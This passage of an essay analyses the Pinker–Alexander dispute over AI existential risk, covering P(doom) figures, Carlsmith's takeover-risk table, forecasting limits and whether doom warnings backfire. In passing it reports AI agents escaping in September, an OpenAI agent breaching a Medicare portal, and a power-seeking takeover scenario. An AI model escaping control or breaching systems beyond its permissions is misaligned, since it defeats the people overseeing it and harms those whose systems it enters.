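Recent events give less support to the idea that builders add safeguards as a matter of course. The September escape came after OpenAI had already paused to strengthen its controls. The problem wasn't limited to the models. *AI #192* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported that in October, outside testers got into Anthropic's internal Slack messages by exploiting weaknesses in other companies' software. In February, according to Semafor, Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards, saying it wouldn't stop without a significant lead over competitors. An AI company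 that stops alone falls behind its competitors, whereas a table saw's maker loses little by adding a guard that every rival must add too. Pinker's case therefore depends more on outside oversight now than it did in 2015.

A good record of pausing AI systems is also weak evidence that people could pause one that wanted to prevent it. The agents at Hugging Face volunteered to end their own runs, so OpenAI's ability to switch them off never faced a hard test.

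### Moods with decimal points

P(doom) is shorthand for the probability that AI will destroy humanity. L’Express' *La probabilité que l’IA détruise l’humanité* traces the term to a Boston programmer in 2009 and credits Yudkowsky with making it popular. It notes that people in the industry have recently offered figures of 0.1, 10 and even 100 percent, and asks how anyone could calculate this probability. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, jokes that when there are too many considerations to keep in one's head, it is tempting to "just make up a number".

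In November, Pinker criticized Alexander's estimates of the chance of extinction, which were one in three in a 2023 post and one in five in 2026. Pinker observed that this made extinction more likely than Marco Rubio winning the 2028 Republican nomination. Robbins quotes Pinker's phrase for such estimates, "moods with decimal points".

He also joked that the year in the title *AI 2027* was six weeks away. The joke is unfair, because the forecast's writers thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI to arrive, and the passage Pinker had just quoted puts the extermination in mid-2030.

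The comparison with Rubio is more useful. It came from a prediction market, where people stake money and collect after the convention. A probability of this kind is a degree of belief, and a standard way to define it is by the bets the person would accept. Extinction makes a bad bet because the winner can't collect. The worried person can get around this by taking money now and repaying it later if the world is still there. Suppose he thinks there is a 20 percent chance of extinction within ten years. Borrowing $1,000 today and repaying $1,250 in ten years is then a fair bet, since he has an 80 percent chance of repaying and 0.8 × $1,250 = $1,000. But that adds only 2.3 percent a year in interest, which the ordinary risk that a borrower won't repay could easily hide. For the same reason, it is hard to infer anything about extinction from interest rates, which Shapira and the writer Robert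 Wright discussed on their podcast in response to the economist Tyler Cowen.

Waiting doesn't settle the matter quickly either. Suppose an observer gives equal odds to Hubinger's view, taken as a 10 percent risk over ten years, and to the view that the risk is zero. If humanity survives the ten years, the observer's confidence in Hubinger's view should fall from 50 percent to 0.45/0.95, or about 47 percent. A forecaster who gives a 10 percent chance of rain can show after a hundred days whether he is any good, but there are no repeated trials of humanity's survival.

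Some estimates do have explicit reasoning behind them. In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith broke the risk of a takeover by 2070 into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier steps had happened. The table gives his figures and the effect of raising or lowering the first five by ten percentage points.

| Step | Carlsmith | Ten points higher | Ten points lower |
|---|---|---|---|
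| Advanced, planning AI becomes feasible | 65% | 75% | 55% |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% | 70% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | 50% | 30% |
| Some unsafe systems seek power in damaging ways | 65% | 75% | 55% |
| This grows until humanity has lost power | 40% | 50% | 30% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
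| All six | 5% | 12% | 2% |

Few people could say whether 40 or 50 percent is the better figure for the third step, and shifts of that size are enough to change the total sixfold. Pinker's phrase is therefore a fair criticism of the table's precision. But unlike a mood, the table also shows where people disagree. Pinker would put the third and fifth steps far lower than Alexander would, and each could give reasons.

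Debate has done little to bring such estimates closer. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute had small groups of worried and sceptical forecasters study the question together for several weeks. At the end, the typical worried participant put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and the typical sceptic put it at 0.12 percent.

Pinker's argument also depends on an estimate. When he wrote in 2015 that such dangers belong low on a list of worries, and in 2026 that most doom scenarios are preposterous, he was saying that their probability is very small. He gave no number, so he cannot be accused of false precision, but his judgement rests on the same kind of evidence as Alexander's. He is right that the difference between 20 and 33 percent means little. But the difference between 20 percent and 0.1 percent matters a great deal, because a 20 percent risk would justify almost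 any delay.

In 2020, Pinker argued against Russell by ridiculing the practice of multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous number of future people. That argument also doesn't apply to Alexander's figure, which is much larger. Someone who believes he has a one-in-five chance of dying along with everyone he knows has reason to be alarmed without counting future people.

### Argument or insult

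Pinker told Alexander that he attacks ideas, not people, but his record is mixed. In 2023, in a passage that Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) reproduced, he wrote that people who discuss the existential threat from AI share "a bad epistemic habit (not to mention membership)" with parts of the rationalist and effective altruist movements. He described the habit as starting with a couple of assumptions and adding one doubtful step after another. Readers can test that argument by checking the steps, as with Carlsmith's table, but the remark about membership gives them nothing to check.

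Alexander exaggerates when he complains that Pinker says people are afraid "because we're male". Pinker's 2015 remark was that techno-prophets overlook the possibility that AI will develop along female lines. But Alexander's reading is understandable, because the projection argument has always mixed a claim about machines with a remark about the men who fear them.

Others were making similar remarks that autumn. Mowshowitz, in *AI #189*, thought that personal attacks on anyone connected with AI safety had become the main strategy for stopping the change in public opinion. Singal called one version the Weirdo Argument. He acknowledged that the movement is heavily male and that some members practise polyamory and attend sex parties, but held that this is no reason to discount their claims. He criticised the computer scientist Cal Newport for contrasting the rationalists' strange ideology with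 the calmer views of people such as Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, who has more to lose from a panic than almost anyone. Singal disclosed that he donates to effective altruist causes. Prospect instead blamed the technology companies for a myth of super-smart men, adding "it's always men".

Describing opponents' psychology doesn't answer them if they have given reasons, as Omohundro and Russell did. If someone offers only a number and a job title, the listener must decide how far to trust them, so their track record, financial interests and associates become relevant. Prospect's complaint that journalists rarely asked where Coxon's and Hubinger's figures came from is therefore reasonable. Pinker's speculation about motives would have some place in a dispute about estimates of p(doom) given without reasons, but he has mostly used it against a position that comes with them.

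### Whether the warnings do harm

The subtitle of Pinker's letter added the claim that "doomerism may be counterproductive". Others made similar arguments. Two days earlier in the same magazine, Korman (2026), in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, used an OpenAI agent's breach of a Medicare portal to argue that the real danger is mundane and that the labs' obsession with a coming machine god makes it worse. Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, argued that people who warned that AGI was near gave the companies free publicity and persuaded governments that they needed the technology. His argument has some historical support, since OpenAI's founders in 2015 and Anthropic's in 2021 both presented their companies as a safer way to build something dangerous.

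Fear of AI hasn't deterred investors either. Anthropic's shares rose 17 percent above their offer price when trading began on 19 November, The Business Times reported. This fits the theory that warnings work as advertising, but it also fits the simpler theory that buyers expect profits and don't believe the warnings.

The events of September suggest the opposite. Within weeks of Coxon's resignation, the heads of the leading companies had signed a commitment to police themselves, and a federal investigation into OpenAI and Anthropic had become public. Wright thought neither would achieve much. He gave most of the credit to the escaped agents and some to people like Shapira. If he is right, the public responded mainly to an actual accident, as Pinker's account of how societies learn would predict.

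Researchers at a conference in Vienna on 13 November asked whether warnings of catastrophe help prevent it or make it worse, according to Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they’re wrong* (2026). In 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster had calculated that the human population would become infinite on that date. Luke Kemp, who studies existential risk, worried most that AI would worsen surveillance and inequality, and said that such concerns do not distract from the more dramatic ones.

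### How people received the exchange

Wright and Shapira discussed the quarrel in early October, before Alexander's reply appeared. Wright is well placed to judge premise 2 because he wrote *The Moral Animal*, which helped popularize evolutionary psychology. His later book about AI, *The God Test*, has a chapter on Pinker titled "Enlightenment Now". Their podcast had one segment on whether Pinker owed his critics a debate and another on "Pinker vs. Instrumental Convergence". In 2022, LessWrong commenters had accused Pinker of ignoring instrumental convergence.

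Robbins, writing satirically as Ayn Rand, scored the exchange two and a half to one for Pinker. Her Rand liked his account of intelligence and his trust in human control of electricity, but took off half a point because he needed fifty pages. Rand also complained that the public "sees a frightened man and a calm man" and has little idea what they disagree about, which in her view is whether people have enough reason to control a machine.

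On the same day, 27 November, Pinker appeared on the podcast of Michael Shermer, whose 2017 column had spread the alpha-male passage. The first question listed in the notes for the episode, *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* (Shermer, 2026), is "Does greater intelligence come with a desire for power?" Bostrom and Pinker had both answered no before Alexander's first post on *Astral Codex Ten*.
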